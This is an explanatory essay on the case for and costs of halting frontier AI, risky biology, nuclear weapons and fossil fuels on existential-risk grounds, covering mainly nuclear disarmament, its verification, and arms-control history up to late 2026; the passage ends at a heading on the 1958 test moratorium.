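# Global halts to AI, biotechnology, nuclear weapons and fossil fuels on existential-risk grounds: what they would cost and require

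## What it means to halt a technology, and who has proposed it

A halt to a technology is an agreed stop to developing, testing, producing or using it. People have called for halts on grounds of cost, pollution, cruelty and religion. Some calls rest on the claim that the technology could end civilisation, and these concentrate on four fields: frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time), the riskiest biological research, nuclear weapons and fossil fuels. The introduction to Bess's *Planet in Peril* (2022) groups much the same four together because each offers great benefits, could do enormous harm and is hard to control, both technically and politically.

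Researchers who study human extinction attribute most of the risk to technology. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the coming century at one in six, while the best guess for natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes is no higher than 0.05%. In *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field, Cremer and Kemp (2024) ask why scholars rarely study how to stop dangerous technologies if most of the risk comes from new ones. The usual answer is that stopping them is infeasible or impossible, which Cremer and Kemp think the field has accepted without enough argument.

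An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea in *Existential Risks* (2002), where he distinguished "endurable" disasters, which people can recover from or learn to cope with, from "terminal" ones. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be terrible but endurable in this sense. Extinction is easy to recognise, but people disagree about what humanity's prospects are, and so about what would count as losing them. This disagreement affects the case for halts because some philosophers regard a permanent end to technological progress as such a loss.

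A halt can take several forms. A moratorium is meant to be temporary and ends on a set date or when a condition is met, as when laboratories suspend a type of experiment until a safety review is complete. A ban has no planned end. A phase-out reduces an existing activity to zero or near zero on a schedule, which gives the owners of power stations or factories time to replace them. Disarmament means giving up weapons that a state already holds. Under a moratorium on a machine that nobody has built, people give up only the benefits it might have brought, whereas disarmament and phase-outs take away things they already rely on.

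### From relinquishment to *Democratising Risk*

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, made an early and much-disputed case for a halt in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. He feared that the products of robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering matter at the molecular scale) might copy themselves and spread beyond control. He proposed "relinquishment". According to a press report carried at the time by the US Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy (IATP), he wanted to limit the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". This goes further than banning a device or a weapon, because it would also restrict research whose uses nobody yet knows.

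Joy cited as a precedent the US government's decision to stop developing biological weapons. The comparison is only partly apt, because a government can close its own weapons programme by order, while firms and universities in many countries were pursuing the research that worried Joy. He thought verification would require scientists to adopt strict codes of ethics. Such a code binds only the people who accept it, but those who reject it are the main concern when a halt is meant to prevent extinction.

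The inventor Kurzweil (2000) quickly replied in *Promise and Peril* that the developments were inevitable and should be met with ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. In another quick reply, *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, a founder of the magazine *Extropy*, which promoted using technology to transform human life, called global relinquishment "obviously unrealistic".

More than twenty years later, Cremer and Kemp, who study existential risk themselves, raised the question again. They argue that scholars in their field dismiss bans and moratoria without first comparing them with the alternatives, and they want citizens' assemblies to have a say in which risks the world should run. They do not draft a treaty or single out a technology to ban. They cite as one example *The Precipice*, in which Ord ranks AI as the largest source of existential risk this century and acknowledges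 that slowing or halting it could help, but recommends research into making advanced AI safe.

Cremer and Kemp also noticed that the same researchers are often willing to stop or delay work in biology. They favour the explanation that advanced AI, unlike experiments on dangerous pathogens, is central to the future many of these researchers hope for. Another possible reason is that halts in biology are easier to achieve, but Cremer and Kemp have seen no convincing argument that they are. Their conjecture about motives would need better evidence than a pattern of recommendations. The pattern does show that few people in the field think no technology can ever be stopped.

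### The argument that technologies cannot be stopped

Bostrom (2009) gives the most careful statement of the opposing view in *The Future of Humanity*. His technological completion conjecture holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He reasons that knowledge advances in many areas at once. If researchers neglect one route to a capability, they may reach it by another, or general progress in instruments and understanding may make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort suffices. On this view, a government that forbids one method of altering viruses gains little in the long run if the tools of ordinary biology keep improving, because a small laboratory will eventually be able to do the same work by other means.

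Bostrom acknowledges that the conjecture could be false. Some capability might remain too difficult however long people tried, or people might be able to develop a technology and never do so, even though science as a whole went on. A permanent, successful ban would be an example of the second possibility, so anyone who uses the conjecture to prove that bans fail is assuming the conclusion. The conjecture also concerns what people will be able to do in the long run and sets no date, and Bostrom adds that having a capability does not mean using it. A moratorium that delayed a technology by fifty years would therefore be consistent with the conjecture, as would a lasting rule against use.

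Cremer and Kemp classify Bostrom's idea as technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own course whatever societies choose. The label fits him loosely, because he allows that a rerun of history might have had no industrial revolution and thinks the order in which technologies arrive may matter a great deal.

A second argument relies on rivalry between states and firms. A country that declines a technology with large military or economic advantages may fall behind one that adopts it, so competition favors the countries that build. Bess gives the usual refrain that if we don't build these things, "someone else will beat us to it". Each country can then have a reason to proceed even if all of them would prefer that nobody did. This is a stronger objection to halts than the completion conjecture, because it explains who would break the agreement and why. But if a government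 builds mainly because it fears its rivals will, good evidence that they have stopped removes much of its reason to build, so a workable halt would need to provide that evidence.

Cremer and Kemp, and Bess, cite historical examples against both arguments. People used glass and steam engines for ceremony for centuries before putting them to practical use. Early industrialists adopted coal-fired steam engines when water mills were still more reliable and efficient, because they could put the engines in towns with plenty of poor people to hire. Bess notes that writers in the 1950s extrapolated from the rising speed of aircraft and expected hypersonic passenger flights by 2000, but airlines found the supersonic Concorde too expensive, and today's airliners fly no faster than those of the 1960s. Cremer and Kemp also cite the 1976 treaty against using weather modification as a weapon, which seems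 to have curtailed further research.

These cases are good evidence that societies shape which technologies they build, contrary to strict determinism. They are weaker evidence of how states act under military rivalry, because no country risked losing a war for lack of a faster airliner. Bess concedes that competition has so far defeated efforts to rein in the four technologies that concern him, which is why he argues for building a system of global governance over the next century or more. The harder test for a halt is whether states have ever given up something they believed would give them a decisive advantage.

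### Steering as the alternative to stopping

People who think halts are impossible generally recommend differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones so that the protection arrives first. A government might pay for vaccines and pathogen detectors now while discouraging research that makes viruses more contagious. Kurzweil proposed something similar when he wrote that society should give its highest priority to keeping defensive technologies "one or more steps ahead" of destructive ones.

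Cremer and Kemp doubt that this is any easier than a ban, which looks simpler, and they find no convincing explanation of why it would be more feasible. Someone would have to predict, years or decades ahead, which technologies that do not yet exist will be dangerous. Because technologies depend on one another, regulators around the world would then need precise tools to speed up some and slow down others.

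Their reply works well against the slowing half of the policy, because slowing a technology everywhere takes the same agreement among rivals as banning it, plus continual adjustment. It works less well against the speeding half, because one country can fund vaccines or detectors without anyone's permission and gain some protection even if no other country follows. A ban also requires foresight, since its drafters have to decide where the dangerous technology begins and ends, possibly before anyone has built it. A government can do both, by paying for defences and seeking a ban on a few activities that it can define.

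### When stopping could itself be the catastrophe

Bostrom's later work on existential risk contains a different objection, which would hold even if halts were easy. He counts a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", the level of technology that allows the highest feasible economic productivity and control over nature, as an existential catastrophe. Humanity could fail to reach it by collapsing or by stagnating permanently, so permanent stagnation is an existential catastrophe by definition, even if everyone alive is safe and content. Ord similarly warns of a society that chooses to renounce all further technological progress, and adds that such a society would eventually fall to some natural disaster.

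Cremer and Kemp answer that most people would not accept the definition, which puts a nuclear war that kills everyone in the same class as a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new inventions. They also see no reason why people could not develop defences against asteroids and supervolcanoes while leaving dangerous inventions alone.

The strength of the objection depends on how broad the halt is and how long it lasts. Closing coal mines or banning one type of virus experiment would leave nearly all of science untouched, so neither would amount to stagnation. A permanent ban on advanced AI is a harder case, because people who expect AI to drive most future discovery would see the ban as the loss Bostrom describes. Together, his two ideas imply that a narrow permanent halt will eventually fail if the completion conjecture is true, and that a general one would itself be a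 catastrophe. A moratorium largely avoids both problems, because it is meant to gain time and does not end progress or promise to block a capability forever.

### What a halt costs and how its parties check on one another

Halting a technology takes money to pay inspectors, dismantle warheads and compensate the owners of closed mines. It also means forgoing benefits, such as a drug that would have come out of an abandoned line of research, and these are difficult to count because they never arrive. A country may lose security if it gives up a weapon that a rival secretly keeps, and people may lose liberty if governments use surveillance or emergency powers to enforce the rules.

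A halt can also fail through leakage, the share of a restricted activity that moves to places where the restriction does not apply. If a steelworks closes because of a carbon tax and its customers buy from a new one abroad, some of the emissions have moved abroad instead of ending.

The danger to those who keep an agreement depends largely on how soon they would learn that someone else had broken it. Verification is how the parties check compliance, for example with a network of seismometers that detects underground nuclear explosions. Breakout means leaving an agreement, or secretly breaking it, to gain a decisive lead, as a state would by enriching uranium for bombs in a hidden plant. The response window is the time between detecting a breakout and when it is too late to respond. If inspectors find the hidden plant a year before it can yield a bomb, other governments have a year to act.

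A technology is harder to halt when it is dual-use, meaning that the same materials, machines or knowledge can serve both harmless and dangerous ends. A fermentation tank can grow anthrax or the ingredients of a vaccine, so an inspector who sees the tank may still not know what it is for. Bess notes that nuclear weapons are relatively easy to locate because they require rare materials and large industrial plants and leave a radioactive signature. He expects the products of synthetic biology to be much easier to make and hide.

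### How much a halt may cost

A halt is worth having only if the harm it prevents outweighs what people give up. When a policy saves lives, governments already compare the two using the value of a statistical life, the sum a government will spend to prevent one expected death. Suppose that each of 10,000 people faces a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year from some hazard, and that each would pay $700 to remove that risk. Together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life for this group is $7 million. The US Department of Transportation used a main figure of $11.8 million for 2021, within a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

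Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this method to disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. They combine Ord's estimates for the next hundred years (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war) into a total of about 17%, or 1.85% per decade. They then propose a package of measures for the United States, including prototype vaccines, monitoring of waterways for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. With a world population below 9 billion, each American's chance of dying in such a disaster is at least five in nine, and the calculation runs as follows:

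- 0.1 percentage points × 5/9 takes about 0.055 percentage points off each American's risk of death.
- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- At $7 million each, those lives are worth about $1.27 trillion.
- Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, as if all the benefit came at the end, the value today is $646 billion.

The benefit exceeds the cost even with the lowest value of life in the official range and a high discount rate. With $11.8 million per life, a 3% discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefit is over twenty times the cost. The result depends little on future generations, since about 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today.

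The weak point is the estimate of risk. Shulman and Thornley defend the figure of 0.1 percentage points by claiming that, in a large set of worlds like this one, the package would avert a global catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. Cremer and Kemp object to this sort of reasoning, and to Ord's figures in particular, because nobody knows how to test the accuracy of such estimates. The argument about pandemics is stronger. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of another by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures in the package would cost.

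Most of the package is protective spending, and the part closest to a halt is diplomacy for a nuclear test ban and limits on missiles. The same method can still give a rough estimate of the most a halt could cost and still be worthwhile. If a halt removed the entire 1.85% risk for a decade, it would be worth about $12 trillion to Americans on the cautious assumptions, and about $30 trillion with the higher value of life and the lower discount rate. Removing a tenth of the risk would be worth a tenth as much. The figures are crude, since economists derive the value of a statistical life from small risks, and a loss of security or liberty has no agreed price. They also leave out everyone outside the United States. Shulman and Thornley note that a measure costing $1 trillion and lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone on their cautious figures,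 but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

Longtermists, who give great weight to how the long-run future goes, often argue that extinction would prevent an immense number of good lives. In one calculation, Bostrom supposes a 1% chance that 10<sup>54</sup> people will come to exist. Multiplying that population by its probability makes even a tiny reduction in existential risk worth more than a billion lives today. By the same reasoning, almost any halt would be justified, however poor it left people alive today.

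Shulman and Thornley reject this as a basis for government policy. It could justify paying researchers large salaries to leave fields that pose only very small risks, regulating so cautiously that people miss cures for their diseases, or raising taxes and cutting pensions and medical care to fund further precautions. A government that tried it would lose the support of most of its citizens, so a democracy could not sustain the policy. They also argue that governments would lose little by relying on ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because the most effective precautions are cheap enough to pass the test and further spending achieves less and less. That is plausible for vaccines and monitoring. But if cheap precautions would leave most of a technology's risk in place and only an expensive halt could reduce it, the case for the halt would depend on how large that risk is.

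## Abolishing nuclear weapons

Nuclear disarmament differs from most proposed halts because the states concerned already own the weapons and plan their defence around them. Nine states held about 12,187 warheads in January 2026 (Kristensen and Korda 2026, *World nuclear forces*, in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI).

| State | Deployed | Stored | Retired, awaiting dismantlement | Total |
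|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 586 | – | 620 |
| France | 280 | 10 | 80 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 105 | – | 225 |
| India | 12 | 178 | – | 190 |
| Pakistan | – | 170 | – | 170 |
| Israel | – | 90 | – | 90 |
| North Korea | – | 60 | – | 60 |

Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bomber bases, while stored ones need some preparation before use. The world total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. The number available for use rose by about 130 during 2025, largely because SIPRI raised its estimate for Russia. Kristensen and Korda think that new warheads may soon enter stockpiles faster than old ones are dismantled.

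### Nuclear war and the food supply

The blasts and fallout of a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people. The claim that it could end civilisation depends mainly on the effects of smoke. Burning cities would send soot into the stratosphere, too high for rain to wash it out, and the soot would block some sunlight for years and ruin harvests far from the fighting.

*Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production* (Xia, Robock and colleagues, 2022) estimates the famine that would follow a nuclear war. The study ran six quantities of soot, taken from earlier work on possible wars, through a climate model and used the results to predict staple crop yields and fish catches. In the smallest war modelled, India and Pakistan explode 100 weapons about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, which put 5 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere.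 The attacks kill 27 million people, and another 255 million have no food by the end of the second year. In the largest, chiefly between the United States and Russia, 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons produce 150 million tonnes of soot, and more than 5 billion people starve.

These totals depend on how people behave after the war. Xia and colleagues assume that international trade in food stops, that farmers do not switch to hardier crops, and that each country gives some of its people just enough food to survive and the rest none. Those assumptions probably raise the death toll, but the model also leaves out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would raise it further. Some of the modelled wars are larger than present arsenals would allow. In one scenario, with 2.5 billion deaths, India and Pakistan explode 500 weapons, but SIPRI estimates that they have 360 between them.

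The main dispute is over the amount of soot. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, a US weapons laboratory, simulated the fires from an India–Pakistan war and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it within weeks. Robock and others replied that the simulation had too little fuel to burn and stopped too early. In 2020 researchers at Livermore, another US weapons laboratory, found that the result depended on how densely combustible material fills the target area. In a 2025 report, the US National Academies also stressed how uncertain the fires and their emissions are. Nobody can test the theory directly, so the claim that a nuclear war could starve billions remains plausible but unproven.

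Even the largest scenario leaves about a billion people alive. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years at 5%, and the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe in that time at only about one in a thousand. Together, these estimates imply that roughly one such war in fifty would be an existential catastrophe. The case for disarmament therefore rests more on preventing billions of deaths than on preventing extinction. Deep cuts could therefore bring much of the benefit before any country gave up its last weapon. In the model, a war with 100 small weapons starves about a twentieth as many people as the war with 4,400 large ones.

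### The prohibition treaty

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted at the United Nations in July 2017 and in force since January 2021, bans nuclear weapons outright. Its parties may not develop, test, produce, possess, transfer, use or threaten to use them, or let another state station them on their territory. A nuclear-armed state can either destroy its arsenal before joining, or join first, take its weapons off alert immediately and destroy them on an agreed timetable. In 2022 the parties set a ten-year limit for that destruction, with a possible extension.

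The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) leaves verification to an international authority that it does not name. Nearly six years after the treaty took effect, members were still calling for progress on a verification mechanism, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*. No party has had to disarm under the treaty, so the omission has had no practical effect yet.

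The treaty has 75 parties, and another 26 states have signed without ratifying. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted its first review conference, held in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026). Delegates aimed to draft a five-year plan of action, according to UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026). They agreed on a voluntary scheme to match victims of nuclear testing with offers of aid, postponed a trust fund for them, and called on the nuclear powers to keep their weapons under human control. ABC Color's *Los países del tratado antinuclear ofrecen diálogo a las potencias* (2026) reports that they also pledged to challenge the "fallacy" of deterrence, stigmatise the possession of nuclear weapons and keep talking to the nuclear-armed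 states.

Supporters hope that stigma will eventually sway governments that reject the treaty. Melissa Parke, head of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), pointed to a new British inquiry into the treatment of nuclear-test veterans and a French law widening compensation for test victims. Both are signs of pressure over victims, but neither country has reduced its arsenal in response, and SIPRI expects Britain's to grow.

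Most nuclear-armed states belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, which commits its members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament but sets no date. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that the treaty's review conference failed in May 2026 for the third time running, and that drafters had already dropped a direct call for Russia and the United States to negotiate new limits.

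### Savings, and the loss of deterrence

Abolition would save a great deal of money. ICAN estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states spent $118.8 billion on nuclear weapons in 2025, including $69.2 billion by the United States (ExchangeMonitor, *U.S., other powers increased spending on nuclear weapons in 2025*, 2026). The total was 19% higher than in 2024 (CP24, *nuclear weapons spending hits record high amid new arms race studies*, 2026). American costs will probably rise further, as the US Congressional Budget Office expects them to average about $95 billion a year over the decade (*Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034*).

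Smaller arsenals are not proportionately cheaper. According to ICAN figures in Al Bawaba's *$119 billion* (2026), Britain spent $12.6 billion and Russia $9.5 billion, although Russia has 24 times as many warheads. The comparison is imperfect because wages and accounting differ and Britain is replacing its submarines. But a state that keeps any arsenal has to pay for submarines or missiles, laboratories and guards, so much of the saving would come only from eliminating the arsenal entirely.

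Dismantling warheads is cheap by military standards, but slow. The United States dismantled 184 in 2020, and at that rate it would need 27 years to dismantle its present inventory. Disposing of their plutonium is expensive. In 2018 the US Department of Energy estimated that diluting and burying 34 tonnes would cost about $20 billion, having abandoned a more expensive plan to turn it into reactor fuel.

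Governments' main fear about abolishing nuclear weapons is losing deterrence, the threat of retaliation meant to stop an enemy from attacking. No two great powers have fought a full-scale war since 1945, and many strategists give nuclear weapons much of the credit. Trade, the memory of two world wars and luck may also have helped, and historians cannot test whether the great powers would have avoided war without nuclear weapons.

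The case for abolition depends almost as much on the dispute about smoke as on the dispute about deterrence, as a rough calculation shows. A 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war in a century is about 0.05% a year. If the war would kill 5 billion people, the expected toll is 2.5 million deaths a year. The Second World War killed some 75 million people. If abolition removed the nuclear danger completely but made conventional world wars more likely, it would still save lives on balance unless it caused an extra war of that size more often than once every 30 years. If the soot did little harm and a nuclear war killed only the 360 million people whom Xia and colleagues expect to die in the attacks themselves, one extra world war every 400 years or so would cancel the gain.

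Disarmament would also weaken some countries' security more than others'. The United States has the strongest conventional forces and might gain a military advantage from abolition, which gives weaker rivals a reason to refuse. Kristensen and Korda think the mixed performance of Russia's conventional weapons in Ukraine could make it rely more on nuclear ones. Countries such as Japan and South Korea, which have no nuclear weapons but rely on an American promise to defend them, might want their own if that promise weakened before everyone had disarmed.

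### Would disarmed states race to rearm?

The best-known modern appeal for abolition is *A World Free of Nuclear Weapons*, published in the *Wall Street Journal* in January 2007 by the former US secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, the former defence secretary William Perry and the former senator Sam Nunn. They accepted that deterrence had worked in the Cold War but argued that it was becoming less effective and more dangerous, because more states were acquiring the bomb without the long experience that had helped the superpowers avoid accidents, and because terrorists with a bomb might not fear retaliation. They proposed immediate steps towards abolition, including longer warning times before launch, large cuts by every nuclear power and a halt to producing material for bombs.

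In *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons* (2008), George Perkovich and James Acton examined how the last step to abolition would deal with verification, the civil nuclear industry, the skills of former weapons scientists and the enforcement of a ban. Enforcement is difficult because five nuclear-armed states can veto UN Security Council action, and one of them might be the violator. Perkovich and Acton did not claim to have solved these problems and wanted nuclear-armed and other states to work on them together.

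The economist Thomas Schelling doubted that abolition would make the world safer, even if every state complied. He argued in *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* (2009) that states would still know how to make bombs after destroying them. In a serious crisis, each government would fear that its rival was about to rebuild, since the first to finish a few bombs could dictate terms or destroy the other's factories. Each would therefore keep plans for rapid rearmament and for attacks on foreign nuclear plants, and would drill its forces to carry them out. Any war could then become nuclear. Today, a state with nuclear-armed submarines hidden at sea can retaliate after almost any attack, so it has little reason to rush.

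Jonathan Schell had already drawn the opposite conclusion from states' ability to rebuild their weapons. In *The Abolition* (1984) he proposed that this ability could deter cheating, because a state that broke the ban would soon face rearmed opponents and would gain little. Defenders of abolition add that the race Schelling feared would take weeks or months, while an early-warning officer today has minutes to judge an apparent attack. A false alarm in a disarmed world could start a rush to rebuild, but it could not kill 100 million people the same day.

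Schell's idea works only if countries attacked by a cheat can still rebuild their nuclear weapons. Governments could protect that ability by burying or scattering their factories and letting inspectors watch them. But the faster a country can rebuild, the closer it is to having an arsenal and the less time others have to respond. Schelling compared a dangerous version of disarmament with a version of deterrence that keeps working, and gave little weight to the chance that deterrence fails by accident. His objection is most convincing if governments suspect each other of having kept a few bombs, so verification is central to the argument.

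### How inspectors could verify disarmament

Verification would begin with a baseline declaration from each state, listing all its warheads and their locations. Outsiders could not easily detect a false declaration. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command put Russia's stockpile at about 4,600 warheads, while SIPRI's estimate was closer to 4,400. The gap between these two well-informed estimates is larger than India's entire arsenal, and several governments now publish less about their weapons than before.

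Inspectors would have to establish that an object in a container is a real warhead without learning how it works. They cannot take and read the measurements themselves, because a warhead's radiation can reveal design secrets that would help new states build bombs. One solution is an information barrier, a sealed system in which a detector measures the object and a computer checks whether it contains more than an agreed amount of weapons-grade plutonium. The inspectors see only a green or a red light. Both sides have to trust the electronics, however, because the host might have rigged the machine to show green, or the inspectors might have hidden a recorder in it.

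*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston, 2014) describes a way to verify a warhead without recording its design secrets. Inspectors fire neutrons through a known warhead and through the object under test, then compare what reaches the detectors. Beforehand, the host secretly loads each detector with the opposite of the pattern a genuine warhead would produce.

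If every detector is meant to end at 1,000 counts and a real warhead adds 300 at one spot, the host loads that detector with 700 beforehand. Every detector then totals 1,000, apart from random noise, so the inspectors see a flat pattern that contains no information about the design. A dummy that adds 450 at the same spot brings the total to 1,150, revealing that it is not a real warhead. The host might try to load one set of detectors to suit a dummy, so the inspectors decide at random which set goes behind the known warhead and which goes behind the test object.

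The method needs at least one warhead that is certain to be genuine. Inspectors might obtain it by choosing a missile at random from an active base, where a state would be reckless to keep dummies. In 2016 Goldston, Glaser and others built a working version of the method and used it to tell apart different arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes. That supports the principle, although a warhead is far more complicated.

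Once inspectors have identified a warhead, they tag and seal its container and follow it to the dismantlement plant. They check that the room is empty beforehand, watch the exits while the host's technicians work behind closed doors, and measure what comes out. Britain and Norway rehearsed this procedure in 2009 with a mock weapon, with Norway playing the nuclear-armed state and Britain the inspecting state without nuclear weapons.

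Dismantling a warhead leaves its explosive core intact. The United States stores nearly 20,000 plutonium cores, known as pits, at its Pantex plant in Texas, about four for every intact American warhead. A state could declare itself disarmed and rebuild quickly unless inspectors accounted for its pits and all its other plutonium and highly enriched uranium (HEU), the two materials that can sustain a nuclear explosion.

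World stocks of fissile material are so large that a 1% error in accounting for them would equal enough material for hundreds of bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear material, defines a "significant quantity", roughly what a state would need for one bomb, as 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium or 8 kg of plutonium. The world has somewhat more than 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, so a 1% error is about 12 tonnes, or about 450 significant quantities after allowing for the part of the metal that is not uranium-235. The world stock of separated plutonium is 565 tonnes in SIPRI's tables, so a 1% error is about 700 significant quantities.

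The US Department of Energy's plutonium balance for 1944 to 2009 showed a discrepancy of about 2.4 tonnes between its records and its inventory of 95.4 tonnes. Faulty measurements and poor early bookkeeping can explain such a gap without any theft, but a foreign inspector would have to take that on trust. Scientists can narrow the uncertainty with nuclear archaeology, for example by measuring changes in an old reactor's graphite to estimate how much plutonium it made. These methods still leave errors of a few per cent.

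A few dozen hidden bombs would change little while Russia and the United States have thousands of warheads each, but in a disarmed world the same bombs might let their owner coerce everyone else. Inspectors can therefore tolerate less error as arsenals shrink, although the uncertainty about past production stays the same. Satellites, spies and defectors would have to help reduce that uncertainty, and states would probably have to pause at low numbers for years while they gained confidence in the accounts.

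### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. By 1989 it had six bombs and parts for a seventh. The Cold War was ending, Cuban troops were leaving neighbouring Angola, and the white minority government was preparing to negotiate an end to apartheid. President F. W. de Klerk ordered the programme closed. Technicians took the bombs apart, melted down the uranium and destroyed the design documents. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991, but de Klerk did not tell the public about the bombs until March 1993.

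IAEA inspectors had to confirm that South Africa had dismantled an arsenal they had never seen. The government offered them access to any site they reasonably asked for. The inspectors interviewed staff and compared the dismantling records with the remaining equipment and components. They used years of operating records from the enrichment plant to estimate how much highly enriched uranium it could have produced, and found the estimate consistent with what South Africa had declared. In the Kalahari Desert, they watched workers disable the shafts drilled for nuclear tests.

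The case shows that verification can work after the fact when a government wants to prove its honesty, but it was unusually easy. One small enrichment plant made the programme's weapons material, so a 1% error in estimating its output came to less than one bomb's worth. The government had also lost its main reason for keeping the weapons, and no rival had a nuclear arsenal aimed at it.

### Ukraine after the Soviet Union

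Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic warheads when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, more than any country except Russia and the United States had, but Moscow held the codes needed to launch them. Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia in return for reactor fuel, American help with the cost of dismantling missiles and bombers, and promises about its security. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it, but they did not commit to fight for Ukraine if it was attacked. The last warheads left in 1996.

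Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Shortly before the invasion, President Volodymyr Zelensky complained that Ukraine had given up its nuclear weapons and received no security in return. Bill Clinton, who signed the 1994 Budapest Memorandum for the United States, said in 2023 that he regretted his part in persuading Ukraine to disarm. North Korea's government had already drawn a similar lesson from Libya, which abandoned its nuclear programme in 2003. Rebels with NATO air support overthrew Libya's ruler in 2011.

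Keeping the Soviet warheads on its territory might not have protected Ukraine. It would have had to take control of them from Moscow, maintain them without the Russian plants that had made them, and face Western sanctions while its economy was collapsing. Russia might also have attacked in the 1990s to stop it. Other governments still judge disarmament by what happened to Ukraine, which gave up the weapons in exchange for written assurances and was later invaded. Any future disarmament deal would probably need either a firmer guarantee, such as a defence alliance, or a schedule under which likely enemies disarm together.

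### New START and its expiry

Russia and the United States began limiting their arsenals in 1972, and their last agreement to do so was New START, signed in 2010. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). The treaty did not limit shorter-range weapons or warheads in storage, so inspectors had much less to check than they would under abolition.

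Twice a year the two governments exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and bombers, and they notified each other when one of these moved or changed status. Each could carry out 18 inspections a year at short notice. At a missile base, inspectors received a list of how many warheads each missile carried and chose one missile to check. The hosts showed them the front end of that missile, with the warheads covered to hide their shape, and the inspectors counted the covered objects. If the hosts said that an object was not a warhead, the inspectors could test it for radiation. The hosts never had to prove that a warhead was genuine, because a state gains nothing by putting dummies on its missiles and counting them against its own limit.

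New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying he could not admit American inspectors while the United States and its allies sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. Russia also halted the data exchanges but promised to respect the treaty's limits. For the treaty's last three years, the two countries therefore relied on satellites, intelligence and each other's word to judge compliance.

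New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Donald Trump wanted a new agreement that included China. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary for arms control, argued that a treaty with a single nuclear power no longer made sense when China was building up without limits and Russia had many shorter-range weapons that New START did not cover. Russia answered that Britain and France should then count as well. China refuses to take part. It has 620 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, so it has little reason to accept a limit that would keep its arsenal smaller than theirs.

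The day after the expiry, the Kremlin said that both sides saw the need for quick talks, but it ruled out an informal extension of the limits (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). Six months later, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that no dialogue was taking place (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman was still saying that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

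Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply.

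Now that New START has expired, Russia and the United States can expand their deployed forces without building new warheads. The United States has 1,930 warheads in storage, and many of its missiles carry fewer than they could. Kristensen and Korda think the Trump administration may decide to load more onto them. The two researchers can no longer check their estimates against the data the two governments exchanged under the treaty.

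## Moratoria on nuclear tests

A ban on nuclear tests requires less of a state than disarmament does, because the state keeps its warheads and agrees only to stop exploding them. Inspectors therefore never need to examine a warhead, and other countries can detect a large explosion from thousands of kilometres away by its shock waves or radioactive debris. Even so, the first attempt to stop testing lasted less than three years.

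### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

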